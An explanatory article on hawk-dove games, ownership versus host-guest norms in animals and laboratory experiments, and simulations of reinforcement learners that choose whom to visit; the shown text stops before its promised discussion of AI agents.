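# Do learning agents that choose their partners settle on host-guest norms, and what would that mean for AI agents?

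## What is a host-guest norm, and what problem does it solve?

A host-guest norm is a rule that when a host and a guest both want something, the guest gets it. In *The evolution of conflict resolution*, from D'Amore-McKim School of Business, the researcher Christoph Riedl describes two friends eating appetizers at the home of one of them. One appetizer remains and both want it. Under a host-guest norm the guest eats it, and under the opposite rule, an ownership norm, the host does. Either rule prevents a quarrel if both friends follow the same one. It also keeps the appetizer from being left uneaten because nobody dares to take it, which happens often enough that the last piece has names. *Last Piece of Food*, from the language programme A Way with Words, lists "manners piece" in English and *la vergüenza*, "the shame", in Spanish.

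When nobody announces a rule and everybody learns from experience, the rule a population arrives at can depend on how its members meet. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) found that simulated learners who also learn whom to visit mostly end up with the host-guest norm, while random meetings produce each rule about half the time. It is much less clear whether AI agents that choose their partners would do the same, and what that would mean for the people they act for.

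### The hawk-dove game

Game theorists model this kind of dispute as the hawk-dove game, also called chicken or snowdrift. Two players each choose hawk, the aggressive action, or dove, the yielding one, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player whose action labels the row.

| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 1 |
| **Dove** | x | y |

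The payoffs satisfy 0 < x < y < 1. A hawk who meets a dove takes the prize and gets 1, the best outcome. Two hawks fight and get 0 each, the worst outcome. Two doves share the prize and get y each. A dove who meets a hawk loses the prize but gets x, which is more than she would have got from a fight. The 0 and 1 only set the scale, since any game with this ordering can be written this way by subtracting the worst payoff from all four and dividing by the difference between the best and worst.

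Suppose that two strangers meet with nothing to tell them apart. The best reply to a hawk is dove and the best reply to a dove is hawk, so one of them ought to yield, but neither has a reason to think that she is the one. The only solution that treats them alike is for each to randomise. Let p be the probability that the other player plays dove. Playing hawk then earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p. Playing dove earns p × y + (1 − p) × x. A player will randomise only if the two actions pay the same, since otherwise she would always take the better one. Setting p = py + (1 − p)x and collecting terms gives

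p = x / (1 − y + x).

This is the mixed equilibrium, and a large population without roles tends to drift towards it. When doves are more common than in this equilibrium, hawks do better and spread. The reverse happens when doves are rarer.

In one of the runs that Foley and colleagues use as an illustration, x = 0.2 and y = 0.6. Then p = 0.2/0.6, so each player yields a third of the time. Both play hawk in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of meetings, and each player earns 1/3 on average. They would earn 0.6 each by sharing, but sharing does not last, because either of them could get 1 by switching to hawk.

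### Letting the roles decide

The strangers still differed in who started the meeting. The agent that started it is the visitor, and the agent it chose is the host. Every agent could then play dove when it is the host and hawk when it is the visitor.

Agents no longer fight when they meet. The visitor earns 1 and the host 0.2, so an agent that hosts as often as it visits averages 0.6, against 1/3 before. The rule needs no outside enforcement, because neither agent gains by breaking it alone. A visitor who switched to dove against a dove host would earn 0.6 instead of 1. (This matches the 0.6 average only because of the numbers in this example.) A host who switched to hawk against a hawk visitor would earn 0 instead of 0.2. The same is true in every hawk-dove game, since it requires only that y < 1 and x > 0.

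A rule like this is a correlated equilibrium. As *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) defines it, each player receives a suggested action that depends on a chance event, and no player can raise her expected payoff by departing from her suggestion while the others follow theirs. In the mixed equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so occasionally both play hawk and fight. A shared signal prevents these fights. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives the familiar example of two cars at a crossing with a traffic light. A driver who sees red stops because the cross traffic has green and will go. For a host and a visitor, the shared signal is which of them is the host.

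It is tempting to conclude that a rule of this kind always pays better than randomising. Usually it does, but not always. A role-based rule averages (1 + x)/2 per player and the mixed equilibrium pays x/(1 − y + x), so the rule comes out ahead only when

y < (1 + x²)/(1 + x).

With x = 0.2 the threshold for y is about 0.87, well above the 0.6 of the example. Above the threshold, two doves do so well together that randomising players seldom fight, and the rule loses more in missed sharing than it saves in conflict. Aumann's own example of chicken is above its threshold, with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0 in place of the table's 1, y, x and 0. In its mixed equilibrium each player yields two thirds of the time and earns 4⅔, but would earn only 4½ if a fair coin decided who yields. *Quasi-Conventions* (Skyrms 2023) gives the mixed payoff as 4⅓, which would reverse the comparison, but that looks like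 a slip, because a hawk earns 7 against a dove and nothing otherwise, and two thirds of 7 is 4⅔.

A different kind of signal does better than both. Suppose chance picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both players yield, only the first yields, or only the second does. Each player learns only her own part. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or attack, so she yields, because yielding earns her (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and attacking would earn (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A player told to attack knows that the other will yield, so she attacks, because 7 is better than 6. Each player earns 5 on average. The roles of host and visitor cannot achieve this, because each player knows the other's role as well as her own. Their advantage is that they are present in every meeting without anyone having to arrange them.

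### In what sense is it a convention?

Driving on the right is a convention. People do it because everyone else does, and driving on the left would have worked too. Whether a rule about who yields is also a convention depends on the definition. David Lewis gave the best-known one in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out its five clauses. Everyone conforms to a regularity in behavior, and everyone expects the others to. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over combinations of actions. Everyone prefers that all conform, given that all but at most one do. Finally, there is an alternative regularity that everyone would likewise prefer all to follow if nearly everyone did. Lewis also requires these conditions to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

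The host-guest norm fails the fourth clause because a host who yields does not want her visitor to conform, although she has every reason to conform herself. She gets 0.2 if the visitor follows the norm and takes the prize, but would get 0.6 if the visitor broke it and shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same objection to the ownership norm, from the economist Robert Sugden. (The payoffs printed there make hawk the better reply to a hawk as well as to a dove, so the point is easier to follow with the numbers used here.) Sugden and the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf both respond by dropping the clause. On Vanderschraaf's account, as Skyrms summarises it, a convention is a strict correlated equilibrium, in which anyone who breaks the rule alone ends up worse off. The effect on others is irrelevant to whether the rule counts as a convention.

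That repair seems right, because a rule for settling disputes will nearly always leave one party wishing that the other would waive it. A definition that excludes such rules excludes much of property and etiquette. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, uses a looser definition, in which a convention is a pattern that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Formally, he defines it as an equilibrium that everyone expects when more than one equilibrium exists. Even this is slightly too strong for simulated learners, which have no expectations and only repeat what has been rewarded. Foley and colleagues call their learners' behaviour convention-like. It still has the two features that matter, because the pattern enforces itself and at least one other pattern would have worked.

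### The mirror image

The other pattern is the ownership norm, in which the host plays hawk and the visitor plays dove. Biologists studying territorial animals identified it first, and the literature calls it the "bourgeois" strategy. The host-guest norm is the reverse, and is called "paradoxical" or "anti-bourgeois". The payoffs don't show it to be an error, although those names make it sound like one.

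| x = 0.2, y = 0.6 | Host | Visitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership norm** | hawk, earns 1 | dove, earns 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Host-guest norm** | dove, earns 0.2 | hawk, earns 1 | 0.6 |

The two rows are the same except that "host" and "visitor" are swapped. Deviating also loses the same amount under either norm, since whoever is due to yield would get 0 instead of 0.2, and whoever is due to take would get 0.6 instead of 1. The norms are therefore equally efficient and equally stable, at least in the sense that an equilibrium check detects, so neither property is a reason to favor one over the other.

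The ownership and host-guest norms differ in who benefits when some agents host more often than they visit. An agent that hosts nine times for every visit it makes averages 0.92 per meeting under the ownership norm and 0.28 under the host-guest norm. The population's average is 0.6 under both norms, because every meeting has exactly one host and one visitor.

Labels other than host and visitor would also work. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, retell Lewis's story of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls cut out after three minutes and residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back. Lewis remarked that the rule could instead have picked the person called, the older of the two, or the one whose name came first alphabetically. The biologist Ilan Eshel pointed out that giving priority to the contender with the longest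 thumb would prevent fights as well as ownership does. So there are two puzzles, which difference a population comes to use and which role it gives each side. The 2018 simulation bears only on the second, because its learners had just one difference to use, namely who started the meeting.

The Oberlin rule uses that same difference. If calling back is the less welcome role because the caller pays, then the person who made the first call bears the cost, and the rule favors the person who was called, as an ownership norm favors the owner. The parallel is loose, because two people who both call back get a busy signal, while two doves do fairly well.

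### Roles, individuals and payoffs

When a visitor plays hawk and the host yields, they may be following a host-guest norm, but at least two other arrangements would look the same to an observer.

A host that yields may simply be an agent that always yields. Foley and colleagues describe populations in which one agent learns to play dove in every meeting, while all the others learn to play hawk and visit only that agent. These visits never end in a fight, and host and visitor average 0.6, the same as under the norm. But the same agent gets 0.2 on every visit, whereas under a host-guest norm everyone who yields at home gets to take when away. An observer can distinguish the two cases by checking whether an agent that yields as a host plays hawk when it visits, as the norm requires.

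The host and visitor may also face different payoffs. Suppose that a visitor who yields to a hawk keeps 0.6, having other places to go, while a host who yields keeps only 0.2. The ownership norm then averages (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 and the host-guest norm (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, so the two are no longer equally efficient. The players may also differ in strength. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) gives the stronger of two hawks a reward for winning the fight. Once that reward exceeds x, the payoff for yielding, the stronger player does better with hawk whatever the weaker one does, even without a convention. When one party yields because its payoffs leave it no better option, calling the result a norm explains very little.

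The puzzle is hardest when payoffs are equal, everyone takes both roles, and behaviour depends only on the role. Equilibrium analysis identifies two rules that would hold in this case once established, but it doesn't explain how agents would arrive at either. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, distinguishes game theory, which specifies what a rational outcome is, from reinforcement learning, which specifies a procedure by which an agent could reach one through experience. In the simplest case, a learning agent becomes more likely to repeat an action the more that action has rewarded it. Partner choice is an agent's selection, learned or deliberate, of whom to interact with. An agent can learn how to behave without choosing its partners, for instance when a random draw decides whom it visits.

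## Which norm emerges when partners meet at random?

Animals often settle contests over territory without a serious fight, and the animal that was there first usually keeps the territory. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) gave the classical explanation in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. In their models, the owner corresponds to the host and the intruder to the visitor, except that the intruder does not pick its opponent.

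Maynard Smith and Parker looked for evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all of a population follows it, a rare mutant with a different strategy cannot do better. Contestants can differ in what they stand to gain, in how well they fight, or in something that affects neither, such as which of them found the territory first. Maynard Smith and Parker call this last kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. They admit that probably every real difference has some effect. They study the pure case anyway, because if a difference with no effect can settle a contest, the differences between real owners and intruders are not too small to explain why they don't fight.

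In their version of the hawk-dove game, the prize is worth V and an injured animal loses D, which is greater than V. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages (V − D)/2. Two doves average V/2 each, and a dove that meets a hawk gets 0. If D = 1.5V, rescaling these payoffs gives the x = 0.2 and y = 0.6 of the earlier example. Animals that cannot tell the roles apart then play hawk with probability V/D, which is two thirds. Once they can tell the roles apart, this mixture is no longer stable, but the ownership norm and the host-guest norm both are.

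Animals don't fight under either rule, but Parker and Rubenstein argue in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that either rule is stable only if fighting would be damaging enough. In the hawk-dove game, D must exceed V, because otherwise attacking is the better choice whatever the opponent does.

The word "paradoxical" has changed meaning since 1976, when Maynard Smith and Parker used it for a rule under which the contestant that is weaker or has less to gain persists and the other gives way. Later writers apply it to any rule under which intruders win, even when the contestants are equal.

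### Why the mixture breaks down

In *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978, published as a journal article in 1980), Selten proved the general result that no stable strategy involves randomising when the two sides of a contest always have different roles and know which is which.

The numbers from the example show why. Suppose hosts and visitors both play hawk two thirds of the time, so that hawk and dove earn the same. Without roles, this mixture corrects itself because extra hawks meet and fight each other, but with roles, a host never meets another host. If hosts drift up to playing hawk 70% of the time, they lose nothing, since both actions still earn the same against visitors. But visitors now earn 0.3 from hawk and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32 from dove, so they start to yield more often. This makes hawk the better action for hosts, which gives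 visitors still more reason to yield, until the population reaches the ownership norm. If visitors had drifted upwards instead, the same process would have led to the host-guest norm.

Skyrms argues in *Correlated convention* that random mixing should produce each norm equally often. Swapping the labels "host" and "visitor" doesn't change the game, so neither norm can be more likely unless the starting point favors one role.

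*Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* connects Selten's model to Aumann's correlated equilibria for games in which roles do not affect payoffs. In these games, the patterns of play that stable strategies produce are exactly the correlated equilibria that treat both players alike and in which any player who deviates alone does worse.

People in a laboratory behave roughly as this theory predicts, at least in that the mixture breaks down. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had people play a hawk-dove game in continuous 120-second periods. When everyone belonged to one population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When the same people, with the same payoffs, were split into two populations that played against each other, they moved clearly towards an asymmetric outcome. But people in the two-population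 design do not alternate between roles, so one side becomes more aggressive than the other, and the outcome is less fair than a norm that benefits everyone in turn.

### The rarity of the host-guest norm in animals

If each species had settled on a rule by chance, about half would favour intruders. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, found respect for prior residents in animals from sea urchins to mammals, and knew of only two species in which intruders regularly attack and residents retreat. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, summarise the same survey slightly differently, as 84 species with the ownership norm and one with the reverse. Related species may have inherited their behaviour from a common ancestor, so they are not independent cases, but no reasonable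 allowance for that would bring the ratio close to even.

The usual exception is *Oecobius civitas*, a group-living spider that J. W. Burgess described in a 1976 *Scientific American* article on social spiders. A spider driven from its hiding place may run into another spider's hiding place. The resident darts out without attacking and looks for a new refuge, possibly displacing a third spider, and the disturbance can spread through much of the group.

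The chain of displacements shows spiders yielding at home and taking when away, as a host-guest norm requires, but it doesn't show that they were in a hawk-dove game. A resident that bolts when another spider bursts in may be reacting to an alarm, and if refuges are plentiful, it loses little by leaving. It would help to know whether intruders fight when a resident stays put, and whether residents also leave when nothing has disturbed the group. Kokko and colleagues cite the spider but also point to a paper that disagrees. Their other exception is the goldeye, a fish, and those observations come from captive animals. The evidence for a host-guest norm in nature is therefore weak, which makes the classical prediction of an even split look worse.

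### Do owners have an advantage?

The obvious explanation is that owners have more to lose than intruders. An owner may have explored the territory, settled its boundaries with the neighbours and built a nest, and would lose all of that by leaving. Maynard Smith and Parker show that even a small difference of this kind can determine which rule evolves.

The model is a contest in which both animals display until one gives up, and displaying lowers each animal's payoff. Suppose the territory is worth 12 to the owner and 8 to the intruder, and the population starts out ignoring the difference. In equilibrium, each animal then gives up at a constant rate of one tenth per unit of payoff lost, because the average value is 10. For each unit lost by persisting, an owner can expect to win 1.2 and an intruder only 0.8. A mutant that persists as an owner and gives up as an intruder will therefore spread,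 and a mutant that does the opposite will not. The opposite rule would still be stable if it became established, but a population that starts out ignoring the difference does not reach it.

Differences in strength work in a similar way. When both animals know which is stronger, a rule that the stronger one yields can be stable only if the harm from injury, divided by the value of the prize, exceeds the stronger animal's odds of winning a fight. The harm must be more than twice the prize's value if the stronger animal wins two fights in three, and more than nine times if it wins nine in ten.

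Field biologists usually do find such a difference. Male speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight, and the resident nearly always wins. According to Kokko and colleagues, later experiments suggested that the more aggressive males accumulate as residents, while other work found that residents get an edge by warming up in the sun. But finding an advantage doesn't show that the owner wins because of it, since a convention can exist alongside it.

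The way biologists collect the data makes the two hard to separate. Most studies record who wins a fight, whereas the theory is about who is willing to start one. Kokko and colleagues cite a study of cichlid fish that left out the 95% of cases in which the intruder retreated without fighting. A convention would have been at work in those cases. But some retreats may be much weaker evidence of one, because an intruder that was only checking whether the territory was vacant had no plan to fight for it.

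### Mistaken owners and endless displacement

Maynard Smith's chapter on ownership, *Asymmetric games*, in his 1982 book assumes that both contestants know for certain which role they occupy. But real owners leave to feed, and an animal that finds a territory empty may mistake itself for the owner. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) found in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* that this kind of confusion can make the ownership norm stable under a wider range of conditions. In a game with repeated encounters, it also helped the norm evolve without the assumption, which earlier models had needed, that owners are better at winning fights.

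A one-shot calculation with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, though much cruder than the paper's model, shows how confusion about roles can affect the two norms differently. Suppose hosts always know their role, but a visitor mistakes itself for the host with probability e. Under the host-guest norm, a mistaken visitor yields. An agent that believes it is the host then faces a hawk with probability (1 − e)/(1 + e). Yielding is its best reply only if this probability is above two thirds, so e must be below 1/5. Under the ownership norm, a mistaken visitor attacks, and an agent that believes it is the host faces a hawk with probability 2e/(1 + e). Attacking is its best reply as long as this probability is below two thirds, so e must be below 1/2. If visitors make the mistake 30% of the time, only the ownership norm survives.

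In this calculation, confusion about ownership destroys the host-guest norm sooner, but only when there is a lot of confusion. It strengthens neither norm. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues conclude that mistakes about ownership do not fully explain why the host-guest norm is so rare.

A host-guest norm can be wasteful without being unstable. If every intruder displaces the owner, no animal holds a territory long enough to raise young, and animals spend their time moving from place to place. This harms animals that need to stay somewhere, and an older idea is that the norm therefore defeats itself. But a single owner that refuses to leave still has to fight intruders that expect it to leave. Fabbri and colleagues cite later modelling by Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt in which the losses from constant swapping do not always eliminate the norm.

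### Intruders with nothing to lose

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, makes the puzzle harder by questioning the assumption that V and D stay the same whatever rule a population follows. When everyone respects ownership, an owner can expect to keep its territory for a long time, so winning one is worth more. An intruder that always retreats will breed only if it finds a vacancy. If vacancies are rare, it has almost no chance of breeding anyway, so it loses very little even if a fight kills it. The ownership norm therefore raises V and lowers D, until D no longer exceeds V and intruders do better by attacking.

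Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It requires that territories last, animals cannot breed without one, and vacant ones are rare. The butterflies meet none of these conditions, because patches of sunlight come and go within hours and mating probably does not depend entirely on holding one. More generally, the effect arises when a rule makes some individuals always lose from some point in their lives onwards. A rule that favors older animals doesn't do this, since a young animal that survives will eventually be old.

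This argument counts against the ownership norm but mostly not against the host-guest norm, under which an animal that loses its territory today can take somebody else's tomorrow. If Grafen is right, respect for owners as a pure convention should be least likely where territories last a long time. He accepts this, and suggests that owners keep such territories because they are good fighters. An intruder looking for a weak owner will test several and retreat from most of them, so an observer sees many apparent concessions for every real fight.

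Kokko and colleagues reply that desperation alone doesn't distinguish the owner from the intruder. If life without a territory is hopeless, an owner about to lose one has as much to fight for as the intruder does.

### When the population determines what a territory is worth

Kokko and colleagues take up Grafen's point that the payoffs depend on the population's behaviour, but they calculate the payoffs instead of fixing them in advance. In their model, only territory owners breed. Animals without a territory, called floaters, inspect occupied territories at some rate, and when an owner and a floater both fight, the loser dies with some probability. A floater also takes over whenever an owner dies. The value of a territory and a floater's wait for a vacancy therefore depend on how aggressive owners and floaters are.

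The more floaters fight, the more of them die and the sooner the survivors find a vacancy without fighting, so their aggression limits itself. Aggression by owners also reduces the number of floaters, but this reinforces it, because a territory with fewer challengers is more worth defending. The two roles are therefore no longer interchangeable, even though owners and intruders fight equally well.

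Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of death rates, injury risks and inspection rates, and started each population with everybody always fighting. 398 populations stayed that way, and 592 evolved full or partial respect for owners, where partial respect means that owners always defend and intruders sometimes challenge them. Only 10 evolved the host-guest norm, and in those the background death rate of owners was on average 44 times that of floaters.

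This explanation seems the most convincing because it produces the observed pattern without assuming that owners are stronger. Adding that assumption strengthens the pattern without changing its direction. In one example, intruders challenge about 40% of the owners they meet when all animals fight equally well, and about 23% when the stronger animal always wins.

But the result concerns how a population reaches a norm, not whether the norm is stable. Whenever full respect for owners is stable in the model, the host-guest norm is stable too. The lopsided count comes from starting with universal fighting, which Kokko and colleagues consider the most plausible ancestral state. The ranges from which they drew the numbers are also not a sample of actual species. The mechanism needs deaths, vacancies and possessions that last, all of which are absent in a population that plays a hawk-dove game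 with fixed payoffs.

### An experiment with people

Fabbri and colleagues tested whether people favor possessors even when possession has no effect on payoffs. They recruited 474 people, mostly students, for 27 sessions at a university laboratory in Rome. Participants formed groups of six and played 30 rounds, each time with a randomly drawn member of their own group. Two hawks lost 25 tokens each, a hawk took 50 from a dove who got nothing, and two doves got 15 each. Either norm would pay an average of 25 tokens per round, against 6.25 in the mixed equilibrium. (The article gives 7.5, but in that equilibrium a dove gets 15 tokens five times in twelve and otherwise nothing.)

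In each round, one member of every pair received a distinguishing role. In three of the five conditions the role was possession of the 50 tokens, and in the other two it was only a color. The instructions never used the words "property" or "possession".

Fabbri and colleagues report coordination as curves over time and regression estimates, and give no table of percentages. Converted to odds, the estimates show how many of a group's three pairs followed each rule in a round, relative to the Labor condition, which is set to 1.

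| Condition | What decided the role | Groups | Odds, ownership norm | Odds, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labor** | Winner of a slider-moving task got the tokens | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| **Treasure Trove** | First to find and enter a hidden code got the tokens | 16 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| **Master Red** | The same hunt, but for a color | 18 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| **Gift** | The computer gave the tokens at random | 15 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
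| **Lucky Red** | The computer gave a color at random | 15 | 0.53 | 5.5 |

Possession led to the ownership norm, and the reverse norm never prevailed, whereas classical theory predicts an even split. But earning the role seems to matter at least as much as possession. People who won only a color in the Master Red condition did about as well as people who had earned the tokens, and the differences between these two conditions and Labor are within statistical error. People who were given tokens at random coordinated somewhat less.

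The 5.5 for Lucky Red doesn't indicate a host-guest norm. Nobody owned anything, so Fabbri and colleagues labelled as "possessor" whichever color had more often got its way in a group's first ten rounds. A high figure for the reverse means that groups often went against their own early pattern. Only one of the 15 groups clearly coordinated on a color rule. *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, a 2019 working paper on the experiment, describes a "bullying" equilibrium with very unequal outcomes where there was neither merit nor possession, but the published article describes play in Lucky Red as closer to the mixed equilibrium. Either way, every group could have used color to assign roles, and hardly any did within 30 rounds.

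The experiment shows that people coordinate on possession when they get the chance, but not how they came to do so. The participants had grown up with property law and the idea that whoever does the work deserves the reward. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this and point to studies in which young children already respect possession. Whether the disposition is innate or learned, the participants had it before the experiment. A learner that starts without it would not have the same reason to favor the host.

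### Agents that cannot choose their partners

For simple learning agents, the baseline is therefore Skyrms's even split. If chance decides who visits whom, payoffs are fixed, and every agent learns separately how to act as host and as visitor, populations that settle on a role-based rule should reach each norm about half the time. Foley and colleagues' simulations without partner choice match this prediction. The theory doesn't predict how long settling takes, but judging by the Lucky Red groups, it can take more than 30 rounds.

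Even without partner choice, several things could upset the equal split between the norms. Hosts might have more to lose than visitors, visitors might sometimes mistake themselves for hosts, or agents might bring expectations about property from elsewhere, as people do. All of these would push a population towards the ownership norm. A population that mostly arrives at the host-guest norm needs some influence strong enough to tip it in the visitor's favor.

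## What happens when learners also choose whom to visit?

In Foley and colleagues' simulations, that influence is partner choice. Their agents learn whom to visit and how to behave at the same time, and they never see what other agents earn.

### Networks that form through reward

The idea of learning whom to visit comes from *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (2000), by the philosopher Brian Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle. In their model, agents start by meeting at random. Each meeting is a game, and its payoffs determine which meetings become more likely. The agents form a dynamic network, a set of ties that strengthen or weaken with experience.

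A network of learners who choose whom to visit can develop a lasting structure even if everybody is equally good company. Suppose that Ann can visit either Bob or Carol, that she starts with a weight of 1 for each, and that every visit adds 1 to the weight of the person she visited. If she sees Bob first, the weights become 2 and 1, and she chooses him again with probability 2/3. The share of her visits that go to Bob eventually settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If older visits also count for less than recent ones, she ends up visiting only Bob or only Carol. An observer who sees her visiting Bob might conclude that she prefers him, although she would have been just as happy with Carol.

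Skyrms and Pemantle also applied their model to the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. In this version, the agents' behaviour changes along with the network. Foley and colleagues replaced the stag hunt with the hawk-dove game and let agents behave differently as hosts and as visitors. The second change is essential because an agent that acts the same way in both roles cannot follow a rule about roles. According to *Avoiding the bullies*, by Foley and colleagues, two earlier models had combined games of conflict with changing networks, but neither let agents tell the roles apart.

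### One round of the simulation

Agents in Foley and colleagues' model use Roth-Erev reinforcement learning, which Alvin Roth and Ido Erev used in the 1990s to predict how people play games in the laboratory. An agent keeps a number, called a weight, for each option, and chooses options with larger weights more often. It has two weights for playing hawk and dove as a host, two for playing hawk and dove as a visitor, and one for each of the other agents it could visit, which makes 23 weights in a population of 20.

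Every round has the same four steps:

1. Each agent picks one other agent to visit.
2. In each meeting, the visitor and the host choose hawk or dove independently.
3. Both receive their payoffs.
4. All agents update their weights simultaneously.

Each agent therefore makes exactly one visit per round, but it may host nobody, or everybody else at once.

The same rule governs the choice of a host and the choice between hawk and dove. The probability of choosing option s is

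Pr(s) = (1 − ε) × (weight of s) / (sum of all the weights) + ε / (number of options),

where the sum covers only the options for that choice. The error rate ε is the chance that the agent ignores its weights and picks at random. If ε = 0.01, an agent will still play dove in at least 0.5% of its visits, however badly dove has paid. Even a host that everyone has learned to avoid gets a visitor by mistake about once every 100 rounds.

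After a meeting, each relevant weight w changes to

w' = (1 − δ)w + payoff,

where the payoff is added only to the option that the agent used. The weights of the other options simply shrink. The discount δ makes agents forget. With δ = 0.01, a reward loses half its influence after 69 updates.

The visitor's payoff counts towards both the action it played and its tie to that host. The host's payoff counts only towards its hosting weights, not towards any tie or its behaviour when visiting. Foley and colleagues treat the two sides differently because agents can control whom they visit but not who visits them. A host cannot turn away a visitor that always attacks, so it can only learn how to respond. Popular hosts get more practice because they update their hosting weights once for every visitor.

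Ties vary in strength instead of being either present or absent, so Foley and colleagues did not have to decide in advance how many partners an agent should have. But each agent has only one pair of visiting weights, which it uses with every host, so it cannot learn to attack Bob and yield to Carol. If attacking works on Bob and fails on Carol, the agent can only learn to visit Bob more often. Agents that remembered how to treat each individual would have less need to choose their partners carefully.

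### Three meetings worked by hand

In this example, a population of 20 has x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, and every weight starts at 1. Agent A visits B twice and then visits C. The table shows A's weights as a visitor and the resulting chances, without the small effect of errors.

| | Weight of hawk | Weight of dove | Chance of hawk | Chance of visiting B | Chance of visiting C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
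| **Start** | 1 | 1 | 50% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| **A attacks, B yields** | 1.99 | 0.99 | 66.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| **A and B fight** | 1.97 | 0.98 | 66.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| **A and C share** | 1.95 | 1.57 | 55.4% | 9.7% | 7.8% |

In the first meeting, A earns 1, so its weight for hawk rises to 0.99 × 1 + 1 = 1.99 and its weight for dove falls to 0.99. Its tie to B also rises to 1.99 while its other 18 ties fall to 0.99, which nearly doubles the chance that it will return to B. B earns 0.2 for yielding, so its hosting weights become 1.19 for dove and 0.99 for hawk, giving it about a 55% chance of yielding to its next visitor. The meeting has no effect on whom B visits.

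In the second meeting, both play hawk and earn nothing. A's visiting weights and ties all shrink by the same 1%, so A is as likely to play hawk, and as likely to go back to B, as it was before the fight.

In the third meeting, A and C both play dove and earn 0.6 each. Attacking C would have earned A 1, but A still becomes less likely to attack next time, because the rule reinforces the action an agent took regardless of what other actions would have earned.

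So a fight never drives a visitor away directly. The visitor goes to an aggressive host less often because rewards from other hosts increase their weights, making the aggressive host's weight relatively smaller. This depends on a fight being worth exactly 0. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged but affects Roth-Erev learning. If every payoff were 1 higher, a fight would strengthen the visitor's tie to the host it fought, and an uncontested win would strengthen a tie only twice as much as a fight.

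The simulations also don't cover fights that cause real harm, because Roth-Erev learning cannot handle negative payoffs without modification, as Foley and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper. Strictly, the simulations apply only to disputes in which the worst outcome is getting nothing.

### Four ways to avoid fighting

Foley and colleagues ran their simulations for a million rounds. None of the populations ended in the mixed equilibrium, and all but a very few came close to one of four outcomes, all of which largely avoid fights.

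| Outcome | Behaviour as host | Behaviour as visitor | Who receives visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership norm** | Everyone plays hawk | Everyone plays dove | Everyone, about equally |
| **Host-guest norm** | Everyone plays dove | Everyone plays hawk | Everyone, about equally |
| **Yielding hub** | The hub plays dove, the others hawk | The hub plays dove, the others hawk | Almost only the hub |
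| **Hybrid** | A few hubs play dove, the others hawk | Everyone plays hawk | Only the hubs |

A hub is an agent that receives far more visits than average. The yielding hub is the agent from the first section that gives way to everybody. It earns the least per meeting but can earn the most per round, because it has so many meetings. In a population of 20 with x = 0.2, the hub earns 0.2 from each of its 19 visitors and another 0.2 from its own visit, for a total of 4 per round. Each of the others earns 1 from visiting the hub and, on average, about 0.05 from the hub's visits to them. The hub earns almost four times as much as any other agent, and over three times the 1.2 per round that agents average under either norm.

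The hub learns to yield because, against a hawk, playing dove earns 0.2 and playing hawk earns nothing. Its hosting weights respond to each action's payoff in a meeting, not to the hub's income, so it would also learn to yield with only one visitor a round, although more slowly.

In the hybrid outcome, a few hubs follow the host-guest norm when they visit one another. The other agents play hawk in both roles and visit only the hubs. Foley and colleagues illustrate this with a population of 500 agents that make no errors and form a complex network of hubs and their regular visitors.

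A hybrid is even easier to mistake for the host-guest norm than a yielding hub is, because every meeting in it fits the norm. It differs from the norm in how the other agents would treat a visitor, but they hardly ever have one.

### Errors and forgetting

Which outcome a population reaches depends partly on whether its agents forget and make mistakes. Agents that forget but never make mistakes can lose options permanently. If an option earns no reward for 1,000 updates, its weight shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original value, and the agent will almost certainly never choose it again.

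Hybrids become permanent because agents that have found a hub keep going back to it, and their ties to everyone else fade. An agent that nobody visits also can't learn to yield at home, so it keeps the hosting behaviour it had when the visits stopped. In Foley and colleagues' simulations, forgetting without errors almost always led to stable hybrids.

Errors lead agents to try options again that they had stopped choosing because of forgetting. At error rates of 0.01 and 0.001, hubs meet each other by accident, neglected hosts get occasional visitors, and hybrids tend to dissolve. Most populations then end up near one of the two norms, usually the host-guest norm, with visits spread almost evenly.

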